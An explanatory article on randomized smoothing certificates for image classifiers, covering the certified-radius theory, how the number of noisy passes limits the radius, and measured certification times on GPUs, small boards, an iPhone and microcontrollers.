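# The computational cost of randomized smoothing certificates on phones and embedded devices

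## What does randomized smoothing compute, and what does its certificate promise?

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. A classifier is a program, here a neural network, that assigns an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with fresh random noise added, and returns the class that the network outputs most often. The size of that class's lead determines a distance, called the certified radius, within which no change to the input can alter the result. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its standard form. Its experiments ran the network 100,100 times on each input, which took 110 seconds per photograph on a desktop graphics card. A phone has far less computing power than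 that card, and a microcontroller (the single-chip computer inside a sensor or an appliance) has less still, so the number of runs largely determines whether computing the guarantee is practical on such a device.

### Adversarial examples and extracted models

These changes come from attackers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines adversarial examples as inputs whose classification an attacker can switch to a class of their choosing, often with a minimal change. A person can usually still recognise the original object in an altered photograph. Some attacks change the physical object instead of the image file. For example, researchers have misled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs.

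To find such a change, an attacker typically calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel value, then nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises the error until the label changes. That calculation needs the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Security researchers call an attacker with full knowledge of the model "white-box" and one who can only submit inputs and read the outputs "black-box".

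A company that ships its model inside an app cannot count on hiding the weights, although it can hope to if it keeps the model on a server. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on phone-based AI, reports that attackers can extract on-device models completely by reverse-engineering the app or copying the device's memory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study that searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models.

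Common mobile formats such as TensorFlow Lite do not support the gradient calculation, which for a time gave some protection. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Liu, 2024) introduced a tool that converts the shipped file back into a format that supports it. Attack success rose from 10.23% with substitute models to 89.03%, and the changes to the input were a hundred times smaller.

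Defences have not kept up. Tsiatsikas and colleagues selected 44 papers on protecting on-device models, of which half deal with model theft and none with adversarial examples. More generally, NIST notes a history of stronger attacks breaking published defences against adversarial examples. A certificate is attractive because it is a mathematical statement about every possible change within the radius, so it applies regardless of who searches for the change or how much they know about the network.

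### From a noisy vote to a radius

The ordinary neural network is the base classifier, f. A noisy pass is one run of f on the input x plus a fresh draw of Gaussian noise, in which every input value receives its own random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier, g, is the rule that returns the class f gives most often under this noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

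The true probability that a noisy pass returns the winning class is the top-class probability, p_A. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every input closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.977 becomes about 2. The distance is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel from black to white, or a thousand pixels by 8 brightness steps each out of 255.

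The reason for the formula is geometric. Picture the noisy copies of x as a round cloud centred on x, with the base classifier's decision boundary cutting through it. A share p_A of the cloud lies on the winning side. If an attacker shifts the input by δ, the whole cloud moves with it, and some of its points cross the boundary. How many can cross? Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst base classifier consistent with the known p_A, the one that loses the most votes to the shift, and showed that its boundary is a flat plane at right angles to δ. That plane lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the shift, the winning class keeps a share of

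Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which drops to one half exactly when the shifted input reaches the plane. With p_A = 0.976 and σ = 0.5, for example, a shift of 0.5 can cut the winner's share to 0.84 at worst. A real network has a far more crumpled boundary, but it cannot lose more votes than the flat one.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone, because the flat-boundary classifier would be a counterexample. A particular network's true safe distance may still be much greater. Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional case in which the smoothed classifier never changes its answer, yet the formula gives a radius close to zero.

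A fuller version of the theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class, p_B:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Setting p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives the short formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the short formula certifies nothing when p_A is one half or less, whereas the full formula sometimes still can. For example, with p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ. Cohen and colleagues used the short formula anyway because they observed that most of the votes the top class loses tend to go to a single other class, so the two formulas give similar radii.

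### The CERTIFY procedure

This assumes that p_A is known, but for a neural network it never is. p_A is the share of a Gaussian distribution that falls inside the region where the network returns the winning class. The distribution has one dimension for every input value, or 150,528 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and no usable formula describes the region. In general, one can only run the network on individual points to see whether each is inside.

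Sampling gives an estimate of p_A, and an overestimate would produce a false certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore work from a lower limit on p_A in a procedure they call CERTIFY:

1. Run a small pilot sample of noisy passes (they used 100) and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run n fresh noisy passes, where n is the sample budget (they used 100,000), and count the k votes for the candidate.
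3. Calculate a lower limit on the candidate's true probability from k, n and the failure level α, the accepted probability that the sampling yields a false guarantee (they used 0.001).
4. If the limit is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain, that is, return no class.

The pilot has to use separate passes from the main count. If the same passes chose the class and measured its share, a class that got lucky draws would be more likely to win, and its share would look too high. A wrong guess in the pilot does little harm, because a class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most one half. The procedure therefore usually abstains, and the failure level already covers the rare case where it certifies the wrong class.

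Step 3 uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, a statistical result from 1934. The lower limit is the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α. Smaller values of p would make such a high count even less likely, so we can rule them out at the chosen failure level. The vote count follows a binomial distribution exactly, so the bound needs no normal approximation and holds for small samples as well as large ones. The Python library function that Cohen and colleagues use returns a two-sided interval, so they pass it 2α and keep only the lower end.

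Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, the sample budget is 1,000, and 990 of the passes vote for the candidate. The observed share is 0.990, but the Clopper-Pearson lower limit is 0.976. Since Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.98, or 0.99. Using the observed share would have given 1.16, so allowing for sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by about 0.17. A larger sample budget recovers some of that, but the budget needed rises steeply with the desired radius. If only 520 passes had voted for the candidate, the limit would have been about 0.47 and CERTIFY would have abstained.

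The failure level α applies to each input separately. If a camera certifies 10,000 frames at α = 0.001, up to ten of the certificates will be false on average. Lowering α reduces this number, and Cohen and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the choice of α.

An attacker may have altered an input before it reaches the device. A per-input certificate, which is a radius R calculated for the input received, is still useful. If the attacker moved the original by less than R, the original lies within that radius, and the smoothed classifier gives both inputs the same class. This guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier with its true probabilities, which the device only approximates with a finite vote. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius of a clean input can therefore still force the device to abstain by moving the input to a point where the two leading classes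 nearly tie. When the application needs only the class, a prediction procedure that skips the radius takes much less computation.

### Training with noise and choosing σ

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the votes are useless if the network was trained in the ordinary way, on clean images. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 194, roughly two hundred times the radius in the worked example. Images with that much noise look nothing like ordinary training data. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed networks trained only on clean images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the median class fell from 91% without noise to 0% at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, which is much larger and has 1,000 classes, it fell from 78% to 10%.

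The usual remedy is to add Gaussian noise to every training image, at the same σ the device will use. Cohen and colleagues found that certified results got worse when the training noise was above or below that level, and too little noise seemed to hurt more than too much.

Even with this training, σ sets a trade-off. The radius is proportional to σ, so more noise means larger radii for the same vote. More noise also hides more of the picture, so the base classifier makes more mistakes and the votes become less lopsided. The usual measure here is certified accuracy at radius r: the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues, with n = 100,000, were these:

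| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The r = 0 column shows plain accuracy. Raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 lowers it by 36 percentage points but allows certification at radii that the lower setting cannot reach. The zeros appear because, with this many samples, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ.

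ImageNet shows the same pattern. In *Robust and Accurate* (2022), Horváth, Müller and colleagues measured 57.2% accuracy for a smoothed network at σ = 0.5, against 83.4% for a standard network without noise. The standard network was larger, which explains some of the gap. The loss is also uneven across classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, raising σ from 0.12 to 1.00 reduced accuracy from 68% to 21% on the worst class and from 93% to 73% on the best.

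Higher-resolution images tolerate a higher σ because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels noise. Cohen and colleagues proved that doubling the resolution in each direction allows the same predictions at twice the certified radius. The small images typically used on microcontrollers will therefore tend to have smaller radii, and a radius of 0.5 on a small image is not directly comparable with 0.5 on a large one.

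### Average certified radius

Many papers summarize test-set results with the average certified radius, which counts errors and abstentions as zero and so reflects both sides of the trade-off between accuracy and radius. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mohapatra and colleagues, it rose from 0.28 at σ = 0.12 to 0.51 at σ = 0.50, then fell to 0.32 at σ = 3.00, although the mean radius among correctly classified images grew throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80.

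*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) argues convincingly that researchers should stop using average certified radius. The radius grows so steeply near p_A = 1 that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. The paper compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class test set with σ = 1. One always returns the same class, so it is wrong half the time, and the other is right on every input with p_A = 0.9. With 50 noise samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 against 0.544. The accurate classifier is ahead at 100 samples, but the constant one is ahead at 200 and at every larger budget.

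Sun and colleagues also found that training methods with a higher average certified radius on CIFAR-10 had a lower p_A on hard images than plain noise training. A method that reduces the computation needed for certificates can likewise maintain the average radius while doing worse on hard inputs, so certified accuracy at a stated radius is a safer way to judge it.

### What the certificate does not cover

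The certificate does not indicate whether the predicted class is correct. CERTIFY gives a positive radius with every class it returns, so every wrong answer it gives on a clean photograph also has a valid certificate.

The certificate also does not cover changes larger than the radius. An attacker can exploit this, so a large radius is not evidence that an input is unaltered. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) smoothly lightened and darkened parts of an image, a change that is large in ℓ2 norm but hard to notice, and tuned the change until the noisy copies agreed on a wrong class. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the altered images received a mean radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for untouched ones. The attack was less effective on ImageNet at the same σ, where the altered images received a mean radius of 0.38, compared with 0.61 for untouched ones. The certificates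 were technically correct, because nothing within the stated radius of the altered image changes its class, and the original image lay outside that radius.

The certificate also gives little protection against changes measured in some other norms. An attacker limited in the ℓ∞ norm might be allowed to change every pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. On a 224-by-224 colour photograph, such a change can have an ℓ2 length of 12, far outside a radius of 0.99. That radius covers a uniform change of only about two thirds of one brightness step. The problem gets worse as images grow, and *GSmooth* (2022) cites two earlier analyses that describe it as a curse of dimensionality. Rotations and changes of brightness or contrast also tend to be large in these norms, so *TSS* (2020) treats ordinary smoothing as unworkable against them and develops a separate version for each kind of transformation.

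A certificate holds against attackers who control only the input, even if they know the weights. It does not hold against attackers who rewrite the model file or interfere with the running program, whom Huang and colleagues treat as a separate group. The certificate also assumes that the device samples its noise correctly. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with one bit in every 64 from the random number generator, which caused robustness to be misstated by a factor of up to 81.

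## How many noisy passes does a given radius need?

In the worked example above, 990 of 1,000 noisy passes agreed, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 was 0.99. If all 1,000 had agreed, the radius would have been 1.23. That is the largest radius that 1,000 passes can certify at this noise level, however stable the smoothed classifier is. The number of passes therefore limits the radius, and we can use this limit to calculate the fewest passes that could certify a given radius.

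### The ceiling

If the top-class probability is p, then n independent passes all vote for that class with probability pⁿ. The Clopper-Pearson bound sets this probability equal to α, so the lower limit on p_A is α^(1/n) and the largest possible radius is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

Cohen and colleagues derived this formula by considering a base classifier that returns the same class everywhere. Its true safe distance is infinite, but the certified radius cannot exceed R_max.

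A better statistical bound cannot raise the ceiling much. Suppose a rule claimed a limit above α^(1/n) after every unanimous vote. If the true probability lay between those two values, every such claim would be false, and unanimous votes would be common enough to push the rule's error rate above α. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gets strictly stronger certificates by adding a random draw to the Clopper-Pearson calculation. In the usual construction of such a bound, the draw typically helps a unanimous vote about as much as 10% more passes would.

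With α = 0.001, the ceilings are:

| Sample budget n | Lower limit on p_A | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Ten passes is the minimum for any certificate at all. After nine unanimous votes the limit is only 0.46, so CERTIFY abstains.

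The ImageNet summary by Cohen and colleagues lists 19% certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 for σ = 0.5. This is a slip, because the ceiling for that σ is 1.91. The full results list the 19% under σ = 1.00.

### Why large radii cost so much

Solving the formula for n gives the number of passes that a radius R needs when every vote agrees:

n = ln α / ln Φ(R/σ)

| Radius | Passes needed, all agreeing (α = 0.001) |
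|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Cohen and colleagues put the requirement for 4σ at roughly 100,000, which is the right order of magnitude but about half the exact figure.

The number of passes climbs steeply with the radius because the tail of the normal distribution thins quickly. Certifying a radius of 2σ requires showing that less than 2.3% of noisy passes would return another class, because 2.3% of a normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations above the mean. For 3σ the limit is 0.13%, and for 4σ it is 0.003%, or about one pass in 32,000. A unanimous vote over n passes can only rule out shares larger than about 6.9/n, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α, so n has to grow as fast as the limit shrinks. Going from 2σ to 3σ multiplies the passes by 17, from 3σ to 4σ by 43, and from 4σ to 5σ by 110.

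The failure level α matters much less, because the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Compared with α = 0.001, α = 0.01 needs a third fewer passes and α = 0.0001 needs a third more.

### Votes that are not unanimous

In practice, the votes are usually not unanimous. For k votes out of n, the Clopper-Pearson limit is the α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, which standard statistical libraries can calculate. One dissenting vote raises the number of passes needed for a 2σ certificate from 301 to 402, and for a 3σ certificate from 5,114 to about 6,800. With 1,000 passes, a 2σ certificate requires at least 991 votes.

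The number of passes also depends on how far the input's true radius exceeds the target radius. If the target is again 2σ, an input with p_A = 0.99 has a true radius of 2.33σ and needs about 1,100 passes before a typical vote certifies 2σ. With p_A = 0.98, the true radius is 2.05σ and the number rises to about 27,000. With p_A = 0.977, the true radius falls just short of 2σ, so no number of passes is enough. Near the target, halving the gap between p_A and the required probability roughly quadruples the number of passes n, because the uncertainty in the estimate of p_A shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

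The same uncertainty makes the certification procedure abstain more often with fewer passes. At α = 0.001, a class needs at least 66 of 100 votes to get any certificate, or 550 of 1,000. An input with p_A = 0.6 will almost always get a small certificate from 1,000 passes but usually none from 100.

### Measured losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

A device that cuts its budget loses radius on easy inputs through the ceiling and on harder ones through this uncertainty. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, measured the combined effect. They took the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released, one for each noise level, and certified every 20th CIFAR-10 test image and every 100th ImageNet image at α = 0.001 with budgets from 25 to 10,000. These are their average radii for four of the budgets, with the loss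 relative to 10,000 passes worked out in the last two columns:

| Dataset and σ | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Loss at 1,000 | Loss at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.12 | 0.055 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.238 | 19% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 | 17% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.276 | 0.430 | 0.501 | 14% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.00 | 0.111 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 | 13% | 45% |
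| ImageNet, 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 | 30% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 0.50 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.602 | 0.734 | 18% | 56% |
| ImageNet, 1.00 | 0.189 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 | 24% | 51% |

On CIFAR-10, cutting the number of noisy passes tenfold reduces the average radius by 13 to 19%, and cutting it a hundredfold reduces the radius by 45 to 49%. The ImageNet losses are larger, but at least one value in that part of the table, 0.602, looks wrong. Doubling the passes from 500 to 1,000 raises the average by about 10% in the other two ImageNet rows, but by 28% in this one, from 0.471 to 0.602. A 10% rise would give about 0.52 and a loss of 29%.

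The column labelled 10,000 passes may actually contain results for 100,000. Sun and colleagues used 100,000 passes and report averages of 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 for noise-trained ImageNet networks at the same three noise levels. Seferis and colleagues also describe the ImageNet comparison in their text as a reduction from 100,000 passes to 100. If the column is mislabelled, part of the extra loss on ImageNet comes from the larger cut in passes.

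According to the abstract, cutting the number of passes by "one or two orders of magnitude" commonly reduces the radius by about 20%, and the title refers to a hundredfold saving. In the CIFAR-10 table, however, the loss of about 20% comes from a tenfold cut, and the body of the paper correctly gives the loss from a hundredfold cut as 50%. A hundredfold cut comes closest to a 20% loss when it goes from 100,000 passes to 1,000, because the step from 100,000 to 10,000 reduces the average radius only slightly. A developer who uses 100 passes should expect to lose about half the average radius.

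The pilot sample also takes up a larger share of a small budget. Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY with 100 passes to guess the class, which is negligible next to 100,000 but doubles the computation for a 100-pass certificate. They note that the pilot can be very small because most votes usually go to one class. The procedure that Seferis and colleagues print has no separate pilot. It picks the class from the same votes it then counts, so their budgets include no pilot passes and the stated failure level is no longer strictly guaranteed.

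### An approximation for the share of radius kept

Seferis and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb. Compared with an unlimited budget, the share of the average radius that n passes keep is approximately

1 − 1.64·z/√n

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share α in the upper tail of the normal distribution, or 3.09 for α = 0.001. The derivation starts by replacing the Clopper-Pearson limit with its normal approximation, p_A − z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n). It then substitutes a simple algebraic formula for Φ⁻¹ and keeps only the first-order effect of the sampling error. The result is a loss of z/√n times a factor that depends on p_A. The paper treats this factor as nearly constant at 1.64 for p_A of 0.8 or more.

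The formula gives 95% with 10,000 passes, 84% with 1,000 and 49% with 100. Relative to 10,000 passes, the baseline used in the table, it predicts losses of 12% at 1,000 passes and 48% at 100. The measured CIFAR-10 losses are 13 to 19% and 45 to 49%, a good match for such a simple rule. The formula fails at 25 passes, where it gives a share slightly below zero, while the measured CIFAR-10 averages are still 22 to 24% of their values at 10,000.

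The agreement at 100 and 1,000 passes is partly due to errors cancelling. Calculated directly, the factor is 1.3 to 1.7 for p_A between 0.8 and 0.99, but it reaches about 2.8 at 0.999 and keeps growing after that. The rule therefore understates the loss on very easy inputs. An input with p_A = 0.9999 has a true radius of 3.72σ, and 1,000 passes can certify at most 2.46σ, which is 66% of the true radius rather than the 84% the rule gives. On inputs of moderate difficulty, the rule overstates the loss. In the two-class example of Sun and colleagues, where p_A is 0.9 on every input and σ = 1, the average radius with 100 passes is 0.756, which is 59% of the true 1.28, while the rule gives 49%.

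The proof also assumes that nearly all inputs have a p_A of at least 0.8. If p_A were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the factor would be 2 instead of 1.64. The CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5 do not fit the assumption well, because more than a quarter of the correctly classified images have a radius below 0.42, which corresponds to a p_A below 0.8. Such small radii contribute little to the average, though.

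Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, relaxed the threshold to 0.7 and tested the rule on LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers text prompts about images. They paired harmful requests with noisy images and had a second model label each answer as harmful or harmless, which turned the answers into a two-class vote. The average radius with 100 passes was about half of that with 10,000, much as on CIFAR-10. They define z from α/2 instead of α, which makes it 3.29 and the predicted losses slightly larger. The right value for CERTIFY is 3.09, because it uses a one-sided limit.

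### Losses that the average radius hides

The ceiling removes large certificates completely while smaller ones survive, so losing half of the average radius does not mean that every certificate shrinks by half. At σ = 0.5, a budget of 100 passes cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any input, but the average stays well above zero. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2023), in *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness*, object to such averages because attackers choose individual inputs, and an average can hide a change in the risk to any one of them.

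Sun and colleagues give a way to estimate certified accuracy for small numbers of passes without running the network again. They first find the smallest p_A at which a typical vote with that many passes would certify the chosen radius. They then use the published results for 100,000 passes to find the share of test images with at least that p_A. Their example uses 100 passes and α = 0.01, which they call more practical for edge devices. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires a p_A of at least 0.81, and 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images reach it with their best network. With 100,000 passes and α = 0.001, the same network certifies 36.5% at that radius.

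Applying the conversion to their plain noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5, with α = 0.001 and interpolating between the published radii, gives these estimates:

| Sample budget | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (measured) | 58% | 46% | 24% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 45% | 23% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 42% | 19% | 0% |
| 100 | 46% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

The first tenfold cut in passes causes almost no loss of certified accuracy at radii up to 1.0. With 1,000 passes, the loss is still only three or four percentage points at the two smaller radii, but no certificates reach 1.5. An application that needs a radius of 0.25 could reasonably use 100 passes, while one that needs 1.0 would get no certificates with that many. The average radius for a network like this one falls by 45% at 100 passes, but that figure doesn't show that 100 passes are enough for the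 first application and too few for the second.

Seferis and colleagues also estimate that certified accuracy, averaged over radii, falls by at most z/√n, which is 10 percentage points for 1,000 passes and 31 for 100. Their measured losses were smaller, but this bound is also an average, so it does not show at which radii certificates disappear.

### Raising the noise level instead

The ceiling on the radius is proportional to σ, so adding noise can greatly reduce the number of passes needed. For a radius of 1.0, a unanimous vote needs about 218,000 passes at σ = 0.25, 301 at σ = 0.5 and 40 at σ = 1.0. As the previous section showed, more noise also lowers accuracy and makes votes less lopsided, so fewer inputs can be certified with close to the unanimous minimum.

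The best noise level for a given radius therefore depends on the budget. The same conversion, applied to the noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks of Sun and colleagues, gives these certified accuracies at a radius of 0.5:

| Sample budget | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (measured) | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 42% | 33% |
| 100 | 0% | 31% | 24% |

With 1,000 passes or more, σ = 0.25 is the best of the three at this radius. With 100 passes, it certifies no images, and σ = 0.5 is best. At a radius of 1.0, 100 passes certify no images with σ = 0.5 and about 11% with σ = 1.0. However, the σ = 1.0 network's plain accuracy, measured with the full budget, is 52% instead of 69%. A published σ tuned for 100,000 passes can therefore be the wrong choice for a phone.

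More noise eventually stops helping, even if accuracy on easy inputs is acceptable. Mohapatra and colleagues analysed simple decision regions, such as a cone, and found that the certified radius first grows with σ and then falls to zero, because the noise carries most of the copies out of the region. This happens at a lower σ when the cone is narrower. At high σ the votes also tend to scatter over several classes. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, the full radius formula, which includes the runner-up's probability, is then more accurate than the short one. However, it does not raise the maximum certifiable radius, because after a unanimous vote the runner-up could still hold all the remaining probability.

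A device also cannot freely change σ from one input to the next. A base classifier works well only at the σ of its training noise, so each additional σ generally requires storing another set of weights. According to Sun and colleagues, methods that choose σ separately for each input usually invalidate the proof behind the certificate, although some newer methods are sound.

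## How much time and energy does one certificate take on a phone, a small computer board and a microcontroller?

A certificate for a radius of 2σ takes at least 301 noisy passes, and one for 3σ takes at least 5,114. The time depends mostly on the processor. A large graphics card (GPU) finishes 100,000 passes on a CIFAR-10 image in 10 to 15 seconds. An iPhone 11 took more than eight minutes for the same number with a much smaller network, and a microcontroller without an accelerator would need almost five hours with an even smaller one.

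### The cost model

Almost all of the time goes into the noisy passes. The Clopper-Pearson calculation happens once per input, so its cost is negligible. The total time is therefore roughly

T = N × (t_noise + t_work + t_fixed/B)

- N is the number of noisy passes, including the pilot sample.
- t_noise is the time to draw the noise for one copy of the input and add it.
- t_work is the time for the network's arithmetic on one copy.
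- t_fixed is the time for jobs that the device does once per batch, such as starting each layer and reading the weights from memory.
- B is the batch size, the number of noisy copies that the device processes together.

Energy follows the same formula, with joules in place of seconds, except when the CPU draws the noise for the next pass while a separate accelerator runs the current one. In that case only the slower job adds to the time, but both use energy.

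Randomized smoothing suits a large GPU because the passes do not depend on each other. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units, and a single 32-by-32-pixel image is too small to use them all. Suppose each batch has a fixed overhead of 10 milliseconds and the arithmetic for each copy takes 0.1 milliseconds. Running 100,000 passes one at a time would take about 17 minutes, while running them in batches of 1,000 would take 11 seconds.

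A batch of a hundred copies was enough to get most of the benefit of batching. Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction on an ImageNet photograph with 100 passes, or 1.5 milliseconds per pass. Their certificates, with 100,000 passes, took 1.1 milliseconds per pass.

Batching speeds up a microcontroller much less. The chip has one processor core and perhaps a small accelerator, and a single image already keeps them busy. Nearly all of its running time is t_work, which batching does not reduce.

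Memory is a second limit, because the device has to hold the intermediate results for every copy in the batch. In ResNet-50, the network that Cohen and colleagues used for ImageNet, the largest layers each output about 800,000 values per image, which take up 3.2 megabytes in the usual 32-bit format. Several such outputs have to be in memory at once, so each copy needs around 10 megabytes and a batch of 1,000 needs around 10 gigabytes. A large GPU may have that much memory, but a phone app usually can't use that much.

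STMicroelectronics says its STM32N6, a recent microcontroller with a built-in neural accelerator, has 4.2 megabytes of internal memory. Even with 8-bit values, that fits only one or two copies of a network like ResNet-50. The small CIFAR-10 networks designed for microcontrollers need only tens of kilobytes per copy, so dozens would fit, but they would have little fixed overhead to share.

Batching would help the STM32N6 most with networks that are too big for its internal memory. *Is Low Power Enough?* (2026), a comparison of low-power sensing hardware, ran EfficientNet-B5, which is 85.3% accurate on ImageNet, on this chip. The chip keeps larger sets of weights in slower external memory and has to read them again for every pass. The inputs in a batch could share each read, but these networks also need the most memory for intermediate results.

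### Measured times on GPUs, boards and a phone

Two papers report timings for plain sampling on small devices, each as a baseline for a faster method. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, tested a form of smoothing that needs only whole-number arithmetic on an iPhone 11 and a desktop computer. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, tested a method that replaces most of the sampling with a calculation. They used two small computer boards, a Jetson Orin Nano, which has a small GPU, and a Raspberry Pi 4, which ran everything on its four-core CPU.

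These are their times for ordinary smoothing, together with the GPU times. Each is for one image and 100,000 passes, and the last column divides by that number:

| Hardware | Network | Dataset | Time per image | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (server GPU) | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s | 0.10 ms |
| RTX 2080 Ti (desktop GPU) | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 15 s | 0.15 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 33.3 s | 0.33 ms |
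| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8 s | 0.92 ms |
| Desktop CPU (Intel i7) | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 194.4 s | 1.9 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | CIFAR-10 | 240.2 s | 2.4 ms |
| iPhone 11 | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | over 480 s | over 4.8 ms |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | CIFAR-10 | 690.9 s | 6.9 ms |
| RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 110 s | 1.1 ms |
| A100 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 123.5 s | 1.2 ms |

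The desktop GPU times come from Cohen and colleagues. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) also reports about 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image.

The networks differ a lot in size, which makes the devices look closer in speed than they are. ResNet-110 needs about 250 million multiplications per pass and ResNet-20 about 41 million. At the same rate, the iPhone would take around 50 minutes per certificate with ResNet-110, instead of eight with ResNet-20. The Jetson took a minute and a half with ResNet-110, so even a small GPU makes certification much faster.

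The iPhone figure is probably for its CPU, because the paper does not mention the phone's neural processor. Phones have also become faster since the iPhone 11 came out in 2019. A small image classifier designed for a current phone's neural processor can plausibly finish a pass in about 1 millisecond. At that assumed speed, 100 passes would take 0.1 seconds, 1,000 would take 1 second, 10,000 would take 10 seconds and 100,000 would take 100 seconds. These calculated times cover only the network, and there seem to be no published timings of smoothing on such a processor.

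The Raspberry Pi timings probably used 100,000 samples, as the caption of the timing table states, although the caption of an appendix figure gives 10,000 for the Pi. That figure shows a different experiment, in the ℓ∞ norm, and its samples are random draws inside the new method, not runs of the network. The larger number also fits the hardware better. With 100,000 passes, the Pi is 21 times slower than the Jetson on SqueezeNet, a reasonable gap between a small CPU and a small GPU. With 10,000, it would be over 200 times slower per pass. If the timings did use only 10,000 samples, a full certificate with 100,000 would take 40 minutes on the Pi with ShuffleNet and almost two hours with SqueezeNet.

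Lin, Mazumder and colleagues trained without noise the networks they ran on their boards, so plain sampling would give few useful certificates. This does not affect the timings, because a pass takes the same time whatever the weights are.

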